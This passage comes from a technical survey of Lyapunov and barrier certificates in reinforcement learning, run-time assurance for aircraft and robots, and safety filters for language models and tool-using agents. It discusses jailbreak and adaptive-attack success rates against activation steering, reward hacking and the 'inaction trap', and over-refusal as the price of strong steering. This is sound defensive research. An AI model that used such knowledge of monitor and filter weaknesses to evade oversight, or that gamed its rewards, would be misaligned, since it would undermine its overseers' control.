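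Some Lyapunov training terms are equivalent to ordinary reward training. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) derives a policy update from a Lyapunov condition and compares it with REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that makes actions more likely when low total costs follow them. If the Lyapunov function V is the cost of the current state and one constant in the condition equals 1, the two updates are the same up to a scale factor, so the Lyapunov update provides no independent check on the cost.

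Gill and Constantiescu keep V separate from the reward. They train V, a network, on stored data from earlier versions of the policy, which reduces the number of trials needed. They add the resulting penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with an estimate of its future reward.

An experiment on a simulated pendulum, using ten random seeds, compared this method with two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO, and two earlier Lyapunov methods, LAC and POLYC. The new method reached the highest reward in the fewest steps, and in a sample run it held the pendulum closest to upright.

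Gill and Constantiescu also plotted the states at which V rose along simulated trajectories. Their method had the fewest of these violations, but they gave no violation rate. Each method's violations are measured against its own V, so a method can have few violations either because its policy is more stable or because its V is easier to satisfy. Gill and Constantiescu pointed to a theorem that would establish stability despite a few small violations, but did not check its conditions for the trained policies.

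*MSACL* (2025) uses the same four methods as baselines, but it trains LAC with a cost that depends only on the state instead of the usual reward. The reward for the new method also counts control effort, so a lower score for LAC may reflect the different objective rather than a weaker method.

Kushwaha and Biron's method, LC-SAC, computes the Lyapunov function V before training the policy. It records transitions under a conventional controller, converts each state into a longer list of quantities, and fits a linear model to these lists. It then solves a standard equation from linear control to get a quadratic V. During training, it adjusts the penalty weight λ by the Lagrangian method, up to a cap.

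The theory applies to the linear model, and one step in the algorithm takes that model further from the machine's actual behavior. If the fitted model's uncontrolled motion grows, the program scales that motion down until it stops growing. The published algorithm also uses the scaled model to predict the next state when it measures violations. Suppose a one-variable fitted model is x′ = 1.2x + u, which the program scales to x′ = x + u. Under the policy u = −0.1x, the scaled model gives x′ = 0.9x, so the program reports no violation, even though the fitted model gives x′ = 1.1x and diverges.

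Kushwaha and Biron tested the method on six simulated tasks with quadrotors and a cart-pole. When the task was to hold a position, it earned at least as much reward as plain SAC, with much less variation between runs. In aggressive trajectory tracking, it traded a modest amount of reward for lower variation. Violations fell steadily during training, but they were measured as increases in V predicted by the linear model.

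They also tried putting the Lyapunov function into the reward, which destabilised learning and made the reward collapse on the quadrotor tasks. This approach, *potential-based shaping*, typically adds a bonus of V(x) − γV(x′) at each step. The V of each new state is subtracted at one step and added back at the next, so the discounted bonuses sum to V at the starting state, whatever the policy does. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so the collapse was probably a failure of learning. For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot correct a wrong reward, even when learning goes well.

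The penalty in the loss does not cancel in this way, because rises in V add to it but falls do not reduce it. If V goes from 1 to 3 and back to 1, the undiscounted bonuses sum to zero, while the penalty with κ = 0 is 2.

### Changing behaviour at test time

Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, leave the trained policy's parameters unchanged. Their policy is a transformer (the type of network used in language models) trained on recorded trajectories to predict both actions and next states. Before acting, it generates several imagined trajectories. The method assigns each state-action pair an "energy", which is high when the pair looks unlikely given the recorded data.

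The program picks the trajectory with the lowest peak energy and gives a short segment of it to the transformer as a prompt. It then generates more trajectories from this prompt and picks the one that most often satisfies a Lyapunov-style decrease condition. A segment of that trajectory becomes the final prompt, which steers the policy towards similar behaviour in the real environment.

The table gives results on 12 simulated navigation tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit. CDT is a transformer trained on both reward and cost, BC-Safe imitates only safe trajectories, and CPQ is another constrained method.

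| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.389 | 1.18 | 9 |
| CDT with the Lyapunov prompts | 0.392 | 0.895 | 3 |
| BC-Safe | 0.151 | 0.602 | 1 |
| CPQ | 0.416 | 3.63 | 9 |

The prompts lowered the cost on nine tasks and raised it on three, with almost no change in average reward. The average cost now meets the limit, but three tasks still exceed it.

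This method equates safety with similarity to the recorded data. Han and colleagues say it works without cost labels because the expert trajectories in these datasets mostly stay in safe regions. If the experts had been reckless, reckless behaviour would have low energy. Like Laidlaw and colleagues' use of a trusted base policy, the method depends on the quality of the behaviour it starts from.

Han and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that the selected trajectory, as predicted by the learned model, leaves a safe set. The bound applies to the real environment only if the model predicts that environment well, and they acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how well the data cover the situations the agent meets.

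| Work | Simulated tasks | Baselines | Violations | Reward | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, 2018 | Gridworld | Lagrangian method, unconstrained learners | Expected collisions, within the limit once a safe policy appeared | Close to unconstrained in some settings | Expected cost, if all values are exact |
| Chow and colleagues, 2019 | Continuous robot control | Lagrangian method, constrained policy optimization | Constraint cost during training | Better balance with cost | Expected cost, ignoring network errors |
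| Gill and Constantiescu | Pendulum | SAC, PPO, LAC, POLYC | Rises in each method's own V, no rate given | Highest | Not established for the trained policies |
| Kushwaha and Biron | Six quadrotor and cart-pole tasks | SAC, reward shaping | Rises in V predicted by the linear model | Equal or better when holding position, slightly lower in aggressive tracking | The fitted linear model |
| Han and colleagues | 12 navigation tasks | CDT and seven others | Average cost 0.895, over the limit on 3 tasks | About the same as CDT | Imagined trajectories |

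The violation columns measure different things, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods. None of the five methods provides a proof for the trained network on the real dynamics. Such a proof would need the verification described in the section on computer-checked certificates.

### When the penalty is the whole objective

A designer who distrusts the reward could remove it and train on the penalty alone. Li and Shi (2026) report such an experiment in *RLVP*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorems came from miniF2F, a collection of competition-style problems.

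Li and Shi compared five training signals, using three seeds for each and keeping everything else the same. One signal penalized every proof step that Lean rejected, with no reward for finishing a proof or making progress. It reduced the success rate to essentially zero on all three seeds. The three signals without a penalty kept the success rate well above zero on every seed. When they combined the penalty with a credit for progress, the model collapsed on two seeds and solved everything on the third.

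A model that attempts nothing makes no errors. The training method compares several attempts at the same theorem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four attempts contain 0, 2, 3 and 5 errors, their scores are 0, −2, −3 and −5, with an average of −2.5. Training reinforces the first attempt most strongly, even if it has no errors only because the model gave up at once. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*.

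Penalties worked much better alongside a reward for the outcome. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a smaller model trained with both committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for a model trained on the outcome alone. It also took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not become passive. Each model solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a capable agent.

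The evidence has some weaknesses. Li works at Pine AI, a company whose agents make phone calls for customers, and a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction. Li and Shi also found the theorem-proving results too noisy to report exact sizes, so they state only which signals survived. Still, all three seeds collapsed, and the explanation does not depend on the details of the model.

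The penalty in this experiment was not a Lyapunov term. A Lyapunov decrease condition with the right target and κ > 0 penalises inaction. For example, with κ = 0.19 and V = x², a system that rests at x = 2 incurs a penalty of 0.76 per step. A penalty for collisions or for leaving a permitted set does not apply to inaction, and neither does a Lyapunov term with κ = 0, which penalises only rises in V. The published algorithm for LC-SAC has a term of this form, so a quadrotor that hovers a metre from its target incurs no penalty if the model predicts the hover correctly. The quadrotor's only incentive to move is then the reward, and a misspecified reward may not provide one.

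### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to train a policy with a Lyapunov constraint on a deliberately wrong reward, then measure the true reward. None of the experiments above does this, and published tests appear to be rare or nonexistent. The comparisons with LAC come closest, because LAC trains on one objective and researchers may evaluate it on another. But both objectives favour the same target, so the comparisons don't show what happens when the reward favours the wrong one.

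Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic and diabetes simulators are suitable environments because each has a proxy reward and a true reward. A researcher could train on the proxy with and without a Lyapunov term, choosing V and λ without looking at the true reward.

The diabetes simulator would probably suit the Lyapunov term, since doctors know the healthy range of glucose and V could measure the distance from it. The traffic simulator has no equally obvious target. If V measured how far the highway's speed fell below some desired value, a policy could satisfy the Lyapunov condition by leaving cars on the ramp.

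An improvement in the diabetes simulator would still have two possible explanations. The decrease condition might have helped, or V might have helped only by adding information about the healthy range, which the proxy had underweighted. To separate these explanations, the researcher could train a third policy on the proxy minus a multiple of V, with no decrease condition. If this policy did equally well, the benefit would have come from the information about the healthy range, which the designer could have put directly into the reward.

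## Evidence from robots and aircraft

A proof about a model can't show that the real machine matches the model. Flights and robot trials can test whether it does, at least in the conditions they cover. Simulations are a weaker test, because a simulator is another model.

### Handing control to a backup

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, say that neural flight controllers are difficult or impossible to certify under US military airworthiness criteria, because they are complex and may keep learning in service. *Run-time assurance* avoids the need to certify the policy. A monitor watches the aircraft while the policy flies it, and hands control to a simpler, trusted backup before the aircraft leaves the set of states from which the backup can keep it safe. As Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) puts it, the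 learned component may still contain surprises, but they should have no effect on safety. (Safety filters are another form of run-time assurance.)

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose an aircraft dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and the backup pulls up with an acceleration of 40 m/s² at right angles to the flight path. The aircraft then follows a circle with a radius of 200²/40 = 1,000 metres, and loses 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) = 134 metres before it is level. If the switch takes half a second, the aircraft loses another 50 metres. The monitor must therefore act at least 184 metres above the ground.

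This calculation needs a model of how the aircraft behaves under the backup, but not of the policy or its reward. If a designer mistakenly rewarded the policy for flying low, it would trigger the backup repeatedly without hitting the ground. But if the aircraft were heavily loaded and could accelerate at only 30 m/s², it would need 229 metres, and a monitor set to 184 metres would act too late.

The people and software around the monitor can also fail. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a neural autopilot that has a run-time assurance module, a separate flight-envelope monitor and a human safety pilot. The crew can turn the module off or adjust its settings.

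*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance demonstration with a test aircraft and an intruder. A monitor predicted where the routes from a neural planner and a backup planner would lead, then chose between them. The scenarios included a deliberately defective network, but the slides omit the success rate and which scenarios the team flew. In a separate analysis, a verifier found that a neural collision avoider always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but not from one approaching head-on at the minimum distance, a failure that a few test flights could easily have missed.

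### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

US fighter jets already carry a backup of this kind, although it overrides a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, for instance after they black out or become disoriented. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

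According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain database to scan the ground around the aircraft's current and projected positions, and starts a recovery at the last instant. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* describes the logic that NASA's collision-avoidance research follows: predict the possible escape trajectories and the threat, decide whether to evade, and then evade. Waiting until the last instant lets pilots fly low on purpose, but leaves little room for error in the predictions.

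The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on F-16s in 2013. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* credited it with saving four pilots and reported that a test squadron was still testing fixes to problems found in the field. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counted ten pilots and nine F-16s saved by May 2020. More than 600 Air Force F-16s carried it at that time, according to Defence Blog.

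These rescues are real, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many crashes the system failed to prevent. We would also need the number of false alarms to judge the system's drawbacks. Even if these nine emergencies were the only ones it faced, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 28% of the time. The system relies on a terrain database, so it would not start a recovery for a tower missing from that database, however many times it had worked elsewhere.

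### Learned pilots on a test aircraft

In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave learned policies control of the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. The Air Current describes the aircraft's "safety trips", which predate the learned policies by more than two decades and monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

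The policies had learned to dogfight in simulation, where they consistently beat human pilots. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so a policy could win with manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft. The team added structural limits before the flights. Engineers could fix this omission with a constraint because they knew about the limits and could measure the loads.

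DARPA (2023) reported that the first flights had no major issues but differed in some ways from the simulations. The first dogfights against a human pilot followed in September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other and that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This does not rule out automatic trips, which neither Kohler nor the magazine counts.

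Kohler gives a total of 21 test flights, while the magazine says that the 21 flights came before the dogfights. If one unchanged policy had flown 21 times without a failure, we could conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 13% of such flights. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million failure-free flights. The X-62A flights support a weaker conclusion than the 13% bound, because the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the testing, so they were not repeated trials of one controller. The safety trips stayed the same throughout, which is why the team could change the policies so often.

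More recent flights also tested the assumption that the policy gets good measurements. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. In April 2026, the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to find and intercept another jet, and made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). A parallel project evaluated updated constraints meant to stop a third-party policy from exceeding limits set by the operator. The published figures do not include violations of those constraints or crew interventions.

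*Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) describes flight tests, run from 2006 to 2008, of a neural controller that adapted as the aircraft flew. When control surfaces failed, the results ranged from a slightly better pitch response to a tendency for the pilot's corrections to make the aircraft roll back and forth. A modified version did much better in 2009, but the unpredictable behaviour led NASA to look for simpler adaptive controllers that engineers could verify.

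### A learned monitor for simulated robots

In *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues built a monitor from a learned Lyapunov function V. They trained V together with the policy on sampled transitions, without a dynamics model. All their tests were in simulation, on four robots with 2, 14, 26 and 58 state variables. The robot with 58 state variables was four-legged.

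A planner finds a path between the hazards, and the monitor picks the next waypoint. For each candidate, the monitor takes all states where V is no higher than its current value and computes a circle on the floor that encloses the robot's positions in those states. If V always falls, the robot can't leave the circle. Among the candidates whose circles touch no hazard, the monitor picks the one with the largest circle.

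Neither part of this argument holds exactly. V met the positivity and decrease conditions on 97.6% of the test transitions for the four-legged robot. At that rate, a run of 880 steps, the average length of a successful run on the hardest map, would include about 21 violations. The program also finds each circle's radius by a local search for the farthest position in the set, and if the search misses it, the circle is too small.

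The table gives results for the four-legged robot. Each cell covers 100 episodes and shows the percentage in which the robot entered a hazard, followed by the percentage in which it reached its goal.

| Hazards on map | Penalty in reward | Constrained policy optimization | Penalty, with planner | Lyapunov monitor, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44 / 44 | 9 / 0 | 18 / 77 | 5 / 95 |
| 32 | 4 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 35 / 41 | 4 / 96 |
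| 128 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 44 / 10 | 8 / 92 |

On the second map, the robot trained with a penalty was as safe as the one with the monitor, but it never reached the goal. Violation counts alone would not have shown this failure. The monitor made the robot slower. On the hardest map, the monitored robot's successful runs averaged 880 steps, compared with 505 for the penalty-trained robot with the planner.

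The simulated car with the monitor had no violations in 100 episodes on each of the two easier maps, which had fewer hazards, and two violations on the hardest map. Having no violations in 100 episodes is still consistent with a violation rate of up to 3%.

### A robot arm with a learned correction

*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) tests a learned certificate on robot arms, again only in simulation. A conventional adaptive controller drives the arm along a set path, and a learned policy adds a limited correction to the torque. A safety filter then adjusts the torque so that, according to a partly learned model, the learned Lyapunov function V falls fast enough.

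On a two-joint arm whose controller state has ten variables, the certificate reduced tracking error by 41% with normal friction and by 24% with five times the normal friction. The table gives the errors in radians, averaged over five seeds, when the arm carries 0.4 kg.

| Controller | Normal friction | Five times the friction |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.417 | 0.398 |
| With learned correction, no filter | 0.397 | 0.327 |
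| With correction and learned V in the filter | 0.247 | 0.304 |
| The same, with a margin for model error | 0.443 | 0.452 |

With high friction, most of the gain came from the correction alone. The stability theorem that allows for model error requires the margin in the last row, and with the margin chosen for this test, the arm tracked worse than it did under the conventional controller. The 41% and 24% figures therefore come from a version that this theorem does not cover.

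The gains also depend on the load. Cirrincione and Fagiolini tested eight loads at both friction levels. The learned system beat the conventional controller in only three of the 16 combinations, all at 0.4 or 0.6 kg. With no load and normal friction, its error was 22.1 radians, or about three and a half full turns, compared with 0.50 radians for the conventional controller.

They trace this failure to the filter's formula, which divides by the squared length of a vector that measures how strongly the torque affects V. Where the torque has almost no effect on V, even a tiny shortfall produces a very large correction. For example, a shortfall of 0.01 and a vector of length 0.001 give a correction of size 10. Switching the filter off near such states reduced the instability but did not eliminate it, and the filter's guarantee no longer holds there.

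The larger test used a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm, with a 35-variable state. Training was stable, and the filter intervened on 36% of steps. But the tracking error was 1.7% higher than that of a conventional controller with an exact model of the arm. Cirrincione and Fagiolini expected no improvement, because an exact model leaves no error for the policy to correct. They expect gains to return when the conventional controller's model is wrong, but leave testing this to future work.

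Their statistical guarantee does not scale to this arm either. At the rate they give, halving its error term takes 2¹² ≈ 4,000 times as much data with ten variables and 2³⁷ ≈ 137 billion times as much with 35. They acknowledge that the bound is vacuous above ten variables. The bound is also flawed in a more basic way, because it caps the largest violation anywhere at the average sampled violation plus a term that shrinks to zero as data accumulate. With unlimited data, the largest violation could then never exceed the average, which is true only if the violation is the same everywhere.

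The most relevant result for misspecified rewards comes from Cirrincione and Fagiolini, who resumed training the seven-joint arm from an intermediate checkpoint under nine settings, most of them changes to the reward. All nine runs ended with errors between 0.178 and 0.186 radians and a filter that intervened about 70% of the time. One reward gave an error of 0.165 radians and a 36% intervention rate when training started from scratch, but 0.178 radians and 71% when it resumed from the checkpoint. They explain that V adapts to whichever policy produced its training data, and the filter then resists departures from that policy. They conclude that designers should retrain the certificate from scratch whenever the reward changes.

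A certificate that a program learns alongside the policy can therefore preserve the effects of a bad reward after the designer has corrected it.

### A humanoid that crept forward

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, reports a case of literal drift in a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall. When told to stand still, the robot crept forward. Its reward for standing still while moving at speed v was a smooth curve common in robot training:

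exp(−v²/σ²), with σ = 0.5 metres per second

This is 1 at v = 0 and still 0.85 at 0.2 metres per second. Near zero, the loss from moving is about v²/σ², so the curve is flat at the top. Let g(v) be every other effect of the speed on the return. Stepping slightly forward might be easier to balance than standing still, for example, so that g has a positive slope at v = 0. The total is

f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v)

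At v = 0 the first term has zero slope, so f has the same positive slope as g. Some small forward speed therefore scores at least slightly higher than standing still. If g(v) = 0.4v, the best speed is about 0.05 metres per second.

The solution is to add a penalty proportional to speed, −λv. The slope of f at zero is then g′(0) − λ. If λ is greater than g′(0), this slope is negative, so standing still scores higher than creeping forward. With λ = 1.5, Bora measured a drift of 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second. The paper does not give the speed before the change, so we can't tell how much the penalty reduced it. At 0.04 metres per second, the robot would still move 2.4 metres in a minute.

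The same problem affects Lyapunov terms. In the earlier example with a mistaken reward of x and V = x², no finite penalty weight brought the state to 0, because the penalty is also flat there. With V = |x| and a required fall of 10% per step, the penalty for holding the state at x is 0.1λx, so any λ above 10 makes 0 the best resting point. A certificate may also miss slow drift. If it covers only the robot's velocity and excludes a small neighbourhood of zero, as some verified certificates do near their targets, the robot can satisfy it while drifting slowly away indefinitely.

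After Bora removed a penalty on turning at the waist, the robot's waist joint stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step. Yet this policy earned more reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%). A barrier at 45 degrees would not have changed the behavior, because the joint never went past that angle.

The tests can also be misleading. In one, a sideways push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%. The program had started all the robots together, so every push arrived at the same point in their stride, and adding more robots would not have helped. When Bora randomised the timing and combined four directions, the weaker push knocked over 3% of walking robots and the stronger one 47%. All of these results come from a single training run in simulation.

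## Barrier certificates for language models and software agents

Researchers who apply barrier functions to language models train a classifier to judge whether a text is harmful and use its score as the barrier, because sensors can't measure harm as they can a joint angle or a height above the ground. The invariance argument carries over almost unchanged, but it proves only that the score stays in the safe range, which shows that the text is harmless only if the classifier is correct.

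A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. In control terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action.

### Filtering the next token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, place a safety filter between the probabilities and the random draw to produce text with a positive tone. The barrier function h uses RoBERTa, a smaller language model that scores a text as positive, neutral or negative. The value of h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two.

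The filter tests candidate tokens with the discrete-time barrier condition, h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x). It sets the probability of every token that fails to zero, then scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. Suppose the text is "The weather today is", with h = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, so that h must be at least 0.4 after the next token. With made-up scores, one step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | h with this token added | Probability after filtering |
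|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 40% | 0.7 | 57% |
| mild | 30% | 0.45 | 43% |
| grey | 20% | 0.2 | 0% |
| awful | 10% | −0.6 | 0% |

The word "grey" would keep the text inside the permitted set, but h would fall too fast. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the model's own of any distribution over the permitted tokens. It corresponds to the nearest safe action in a robot's filter.

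A language model's dynamics are exact, because the next state is the old text plus the chosen token, whereas a robot's filter depends on an imperfect dynamics model. If h starts at or above zero and a permitted token always exists, h never becomes negative.

Neither condition is guaranteed. The published algorithm tests tokens from most to least likely until it finds a set number of permitted ones, but it doesn't specify what to do if there are fewer. A prompt may also start outside the permitted set. From h = −0.5, the barrier condition only requires h to rise to at least −0.4, then −0.32, and so on, so h can stay slightly negative forever.

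The score is a bigger weakness. RoBERTa was trained on complete texts, and Miyaoka and Inoue warn that it may misjudge fragments such as "It is a". A filter that looks one token ahead can also be too strict. In their example, it may block "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" at "clumsy", even though the sentence ends well. Their alternative generates blocks of several tokens and tests h only at the end of each block. The text can then leave the permitted set within a block, just as a vehicle checked only at sampling times can cut a corner between them.

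The implementation uses Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, without changing its parameters. RoBERTa's training labels determine what the system treats as undesirable, so a cheerful text with instructions for making a weapon could pass the filter.

### Steering the hidden state

A text filter has to run the classifier again for every candidate token. Classifying the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that the network computes internally for each token, takes less computation. BarrierSteer, the method introduced in *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), uses the hidden state as the system's state and an edit to it as the action.

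They first collect hidden states from safe and unsafe responses, and train a small network b to be non-negative on the safe ones and negative on the unsafe ones. The labels apply to whole responses, so every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, even a polite opening. Write z for the hidden state at the layer where the filter acts. For each new token:

1. The language model computes z. If b(z) ≥ 0, the filter does nothing.
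2. If b(z) is negative, the filter treats the change since the previous token, z − z_prev, as the system's velocity. It finds the nearest velocity u that satisfies ∇b(z)·u ≥ −αb(z), where α sets the strength of the steering.
3. It replaces z with z_prev + u. The later layers compute the token probabilities from this new hidden state.

This is the quadratic program of an ordinary safety filter, and its solution is again a short formula. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, b(z) = z, and α = 0.01, the value in the main experiments. If the previous state was 0.3 and the model computes −0.2 as the next one, the proposed velocity is −0.5. The filter changes it to 0.002, so the new state is 0.302, which is safe.

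But if the previous state was −0.1, the new one is −0.098. If the model kept computing −0.2 at each step, the state would take 50 tokens to reach zero. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one step may not bring the state into the safe set.

They prove that the edited velocity satisfies the barrier condition, and that under certain assumptions the hidden state stays in the learned safe set or approaches it exponentially. One assumption is that the difference between successive hidden states closely approximates the motion over one step. The actual next hidden state depends on which token the model samples and how the network processes it, so unlike the text filter, this one needs an approximate dynamics model.

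### What steering achieved, and what it cost

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests and of methods for disguising them so that a model complies. They trained the barriers on 320 harmful behaviours and tested them on 80 others, using the same nine attack methods for both. They also ran an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that work against the defended model. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer, averaged over five runs.

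| Model | Success of the nine attacks | Success of the adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
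| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The defence cut the success rates of the nine familiar attacks to nearly zero, with little loss on most measures. The adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma, though results varied widely between runs, and Tran and colleagues warn against reading the near-zero figures as absolute robustness. A HarmBench classifier was used to identify harmful responses, so any that it missed would make the defence look more effective than it was.

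The paper describes the models' general abilities as preserved, but Qwen2's mathematics score fell by almost half. The cause may be something in the shared set-up rather than the barrier, because three of the four other hidden-state methods in the comparison reduced the score to between 12 and 13, and BarrierSteer with α ten times smaller still gave 13.0.

Stronger steering makes the model less useful. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 1 reduced the success rate of the adaptive attack from 25% to 3%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered the general knowledge score from 56 to 38. This approaches the degenerate case in which a model avoids harmful output by refusing every prompt.

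In another experiment, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and merged them into one:

B = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb₁₄) )

B is never larger than the smallest of the 14 barriers, so B ≥ 0 implies that all 14 are satisfied. On Qwen2, the share of harmful responses was 22.8% without steering, an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and 0.9% with the merged barrier.

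These results are for κ = 0.01, which makes B a very loose approximation to the smallest barrier. B is then negative unless at least one barrier exceeds ln(14)/0.01 ≈ 264, so the filter probably steers at almost every token. With κ = 10, B follows the smallest barrier closely, but 8.5% of responses were harmful, more than with an average single barrier. The merged barrier may therefore succeed more because it steers constantly than because it combines the 14 safe sets accurately.

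### A safe hidden state is not safe text

Tran and colleagues say BarrierSteer does not provide a worst-case safety guarantee. One of their two reasons is that the safety data are finite while the space of possible texts and hidden states is extremely large, so a learned barrier can't certify every trajectory.

The second problem is that the later layers and the random draw can produce unsafe text even from a hidden state that the classifier scores as safe. More training data would help with the first problem, but it can't fully remove the second. If the model continues from some hidden state with a harmful sentence in 1% of draws, neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is the right label for every draw. A certificate would have to bound the probability of harm, as the supermartingale certificates do for noisy machines, and cover everything that happens after the layer where the filter acts.

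The theorem therefore concerns the learned barrier's value in a local model of the hidden state. Tests are needed to show that a safe value corresponds to harmless text, and the adaptive attack shows how much their results can depend on the attacker.

### Proofs for an idealised transformer

A third approach models what happens inside the network between one token and the next. In a transformer, each token is a vector that changes as it passes through the layers. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) treats depth as time and describes this change with a differential equation. The controller can change only the first token's vector. The barrier is a toxicity threshold minus a classifier's score for the last token's vector, which the model uses to predict the next token.

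The first token influences the last one only through attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information. The control therefore doesn't immediately affect the rate at which h changes, only how that rate changes, just as a car's accelerator affects its position only by changing its speed.

Silvestre and colleagues prove that, in any given state, almost every choice of attention weights lets the first token push the last one in every direction. Any smooth score whose slope is never zero then gives a valid barrier function. They do not cover how to design the controller.

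The condition on the slope can't hold everywhere, though, because the vectors in this model lie on a closed surface. Any smooth score on such a surface has a highest and a lowest point, and its slope is zero at both. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits its guarantee to a region that excludes such points. It also requires checking the weights of the particular model, because a condition that holds for "almost every" choice of weights may not hold for the one in use.

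Their main addition is a safety margin, because an ordinary barrier filter lets h approach zero. Singh and colleagues use a function that becomes infinite at a margin ε:

V(h) = ln( h / (h − ε) )

With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at h = 0.3 and 2.4 at h = 0.11, and it grows without limit as h approaches 0.1. The controller must satisfy dV/dt ≤ −β(V − V(h_c)), where h_c is a desired clearance larger than ε and β is a positive rate. The paper proves that h then never falls below the smaller of h_c and its starting value. The prompt must start beyond the margin, and h must not be falling too fast at the start.

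The simulation had two tokens, each a point on a circle, and one attention head. The "toxicity" score measured how far the second token was from a chosen safe direction. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a filter like the one Silvestre and colleagues propose. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3% breached the margin. The theorem assumes that the control changes continuously, and Singh and colleagues suggest that updating it in discrete steps may explain these breaches.

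The larger clearance required about 56 times as much control effort and only partly protected against an adversarial disturbance of the control. At one disturbance strength, 18% of runs crossed the threshold, compared with 55% for the ordinary filter. At twice that strength, 65% crossed it, compared with 78% for the ordinary filter.

The experiment generated no text, so it didn't measure the rate of harmful output or the quality of the text. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models. Their margin can absorb small errors in the score. For example, if the filter uses a smooth substitute that always stays within η of the real classifier, the real classifier keeps a margin of ε − η. But η bounds only the difference between the two classifiers, not how far either one is from a reader's judgement.

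### Certifying tool calls

A software agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, for example to read a file or send an email. Some harms, such as the deletion of a database, are then facts about the software environment rather than judgements about text. Baheri and Wei (2026) build a certificate on facts of this kind in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*.

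The language model is the controller, and the software around it is the system to be modelled. An engineer describes the state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which hands control to a person. A filter lists the permitted actions in each state.

Baheri and Wei estimate the dynamics from logs and bound the risk in four steps:

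1. For each state and action, count how often each outcome followed.
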